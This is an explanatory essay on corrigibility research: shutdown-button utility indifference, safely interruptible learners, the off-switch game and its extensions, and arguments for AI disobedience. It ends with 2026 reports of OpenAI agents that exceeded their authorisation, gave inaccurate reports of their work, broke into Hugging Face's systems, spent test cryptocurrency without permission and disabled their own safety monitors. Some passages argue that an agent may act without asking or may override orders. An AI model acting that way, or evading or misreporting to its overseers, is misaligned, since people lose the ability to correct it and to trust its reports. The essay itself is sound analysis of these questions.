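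*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must also not deceive them, must repair or report broken safety measures, and must build only corrigible machines. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an agent treat a shutdown button this way. The agent gains by preventing a press if the reward for shutting down is too small, and by causing one if it is too large. They therefore tried "utility indifference", which sets the reward so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. The agent then has no incentive to change the chance of a press, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. If it writes the software for construction machinery, for example, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience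 to make the machinery obey the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still wide open.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that learn by trial and error. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time the robot goes out, and a person then has to shut it down and carry it in. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, so the interruptions unintentionally teach the robot to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether an agent does so can depend on a detail of its learning method. Q-learning values an action by the best action that could follow it, so interruptions don't distort the values. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the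 action that actually followed, even if a person forced it, so an agent using Sarsa can learn to avoid interruptions. A small change to Sarsa's update rule fixes this.

However, a robot that takes no account of interruptions can't prepare for them. If someone stops it at two o'clock every night, it should first put down any box it is carrying. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions like this might need a completely different solution.

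### Act, switch off or wait

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot would benefit from leaving its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considers an action on a person's behalf. It can switch itself off, act without giving her a chance to stop it, or tell her what it intends and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is good for her, but it isn't sure what that is.

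As an illustration, suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. The robot can't tell which value applies, but she can.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Wait for a person who makes no mistakes | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Her decision gives the robot information, like a user's answer to LookOut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a person who always decides correctly is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good should wait, since waiting is worth 9.9 and acting 9.7.

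The result depends on the person being more likely to press the switch when the action is bad. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of what the robot was about to do, waiting would be worth −1, which is worse than switching off. A robot that believes the person presses at random makes the same calculation and has no reason to leave her the switch. The robot must also be uncertain about the action's value. If it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting for a person who never makes mistakes and loses by waiting for one who might decide wrongly.

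### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, and the person decides wrongly one time in five:

- **Act:** 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5
- **Wait:** 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4

The robot should now act without waiting. The person would stop four out of five harmful actions, which saves 0.8 on average, but she would also stop a fifth of the good ones, which loses 1.9. Waiting would be better only if she were wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. If the robot were only 60% sure that the action is good, it should wait for the same person, because waiting would then be worth 3.2. When she is wrong one time in five, waiting is best if the probability that the action is good is between about 33% and 89%.

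Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child a big red off switch, since the car's task is clear and the child can't judge how well it is driving.

In their own model of human error, people are most often wrong when little is at stake. They assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is then:

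Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when her decisions follow the action's value more closely. The robot should wait when Δ is positive.

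The robot may be overconfident, though. Suppose the robot that is 95% sure is right only 60% of the time. It will still act without waiting for the person, which is worth −2 on average, whereas waiting for the same imperfect person would have been worth 3.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot too uncertain reduces its usefulness, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They recommend that designers represent the robot's uncertainty accurately.

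### Objections and extensions

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The basic trade-off therefore does not require the robot's belief to be normally distributed or people to make mistakes mostly when little is at stake.

The original game also assumes that waiting carries no penalty. Freedman and Gleave later showed that its main results need this assumption. In the example, a robot that is 95% sure gains 1 by waiting for a faultless person, so it should act alone if interrupting her does more harm than that. It gains far less by waiting for someone who approves almost everything. If a person stopped only 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, and no good ones, waiting would add only about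 0.14, and even a slight penalty for asking would cancel it out. By this reasoning, an agent has grounds to stop showing prompts to people who approve them without checking.

Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper objection the year before the game appeared. They imagined an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expected to correct it by telling it when they were dissatisfied. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and willing to learn. But it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to reach the goal and the programmers' mistake is in the goal itself.

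The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's goal is the person's good. Building that goal into a machine is a large part of what is still unsolved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their game. The robot can learn what the person wants only from how she uses the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might have less reason to let her keep control of the switch.

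Some researchers have proposed making shutdown the agent's goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that such an agent would press its own off button if it could. If it became able to escape human control, it would shut down without harming anyone, and its builders would learn that it had become dangerous.

Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent rewarded too highly for shutting down might misbehave to get people to press the button. They found that even an indifferent agent can gain from having the button pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it arranges for someone to press the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The compensation for being shut down is set to match the unpressed case, so the agent now expects 10 either way. *Shutdown-seeking AI* replies that the incentive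 to manipulate people is a less serious problem than it seems.

### When each knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In one of its examples, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

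| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is as likely to crash the computer as to work. A user with version 2.0 should agree. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. But the assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. That adds the +3 in the top left of the table and raises the average to 7/4. The best plan therefore sometimes denies the user a chance to say no, even though the user makes no mistakes and the assistant aims only to help.

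The assistant can fix this by telling the user which kind of code it has. The user can then make every decision correctly, which raises the average to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions.

Partial remedies are less reliable, because giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can mean that the assistant asks less often under the best plan. Letting the two exchange short messages can have the same effect. More information or communication never lowers the best average result, but a designer can't assume that a better display will also make an agent defer more often. Garber and colleagues still assume a single decision, a rational person and that asking has no downside, so they have shown that these effects are possible but haven't established that they are common.

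### Refusing a mistaken order

Researchers on corrigibility worry about agents that don't obey. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, is more concerned that cooperative AI systems obey too readily. A guide dog learns to stay put if its handler tells it to go forward while a car is coming. Mirsky wants artificial teammates to have this ability, and describes five steps for deciding when to use it:

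1. Keep standing goals in view, such as the handler's safety.
2. Work out what the handler wants now.
3. Infer how the handler plans to get it.
4. Check whether that plan conflicts with any of the goals.
5. If it does, suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the order.

The third step lets an agent object early. A guide robot might recognise that the next turn is safe but the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. It could then propose a different route before they get there. Falcone and Castelfranchi would call this critical help. It also fits the analysis by Garber and colleagues, since the robot knows about the crossing and the handler knows the destination, so neither should make every decision alone.

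Mirsky gives an example of disobedience for each of six levels of autonomy, and some are more convincing than others. A robot vacuum cleaner that refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path does little harm if it is mistaken. A grammar checker that corrects an error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion is riskier, because the user may have had a good reason to dismiss it and the correction could change the document's meaning.

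When the guide dog or the vacuum cleaner refuses to act, the person is usually free to try something else, but an agent that refuses to stop takes away the means of correcting it. However, Soares and colleagues pointed out that an agent in charge of heavy machinery might endanger people nearby if it let go of the controls as soon as it received the signal to stop. The designer of such a machine has to work out in advance what a safe stop involves. A car on a motorway, for instance, should delay the stop for the few seconds it needs to pull over, but it should not be able to refuse to stop.

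Mirsky also argues that researchers should start with settings where the agent and its human teammates share goals, that the boundaries of the agent's autonomy should be clear, and that its designers should keep "ultimate control". Mirsky warns that someone could turn an agent's ability to disobey against the agent's own safeguards.

The two sides therefore agree more than their vocabulary suggests, since Mirsky would let an agent refuse its user but not its designers. But Mirsky assumes that the agent's goals are right, while Soares and colleagues want people to be able to correct an agent whose goals are wrong. An agent with a mistaken goal could follow all five of Mirsky's steps and still refuse a sensible order.

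### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do more complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or how it reported its work to users.

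The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had described a similar trade-off, in which an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

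The comparison is loose, because nobody has shown that a language model decides whether to ask by calculating expected utility. Training may explain the behavior better. If training rewards finished tasks, an agent that stops to ask may receive less reward, much as the warehouse robot did when it went out in the rain. This is speculation, and OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause.

Other OpenAI agents had already crossed boundaries outside such tests. In July, a group of them left a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours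 later. The off switch in the game works instantly, but in practice somebody has to see the alarm, understand it and decide what to do, and the agent may still be running in the meantime.

More cases came to light in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed four incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left this out of its report. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that two coding agents weakened the monitoring of their work, and that OpenAI did not know whether they had followed instructions too eagerly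 or tended to evade monitoring.

The robot in the off-switch game tells the person what it is about to do, and she can judge whether the action is good. In several of the 2026 cases, the agent didn't ask first or gave a false or incomplete report afterwards. Even an agent that would obey any order to stop is hard to control if nobody knows there is something to stop. Limits enforced outside the agent, such as a sandbox, don't depend on it asking or reporting truthfully, though the September incident shows they can have gaps.

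California sued OpenAI in November. Arntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges* that the state accuses the company of failing to contain experimental agents and misleading the public about its safety measures. These are allegations, and even an accurate count of incidents would not give a failure rate unless we also knew how many tasks the agents had carried out.
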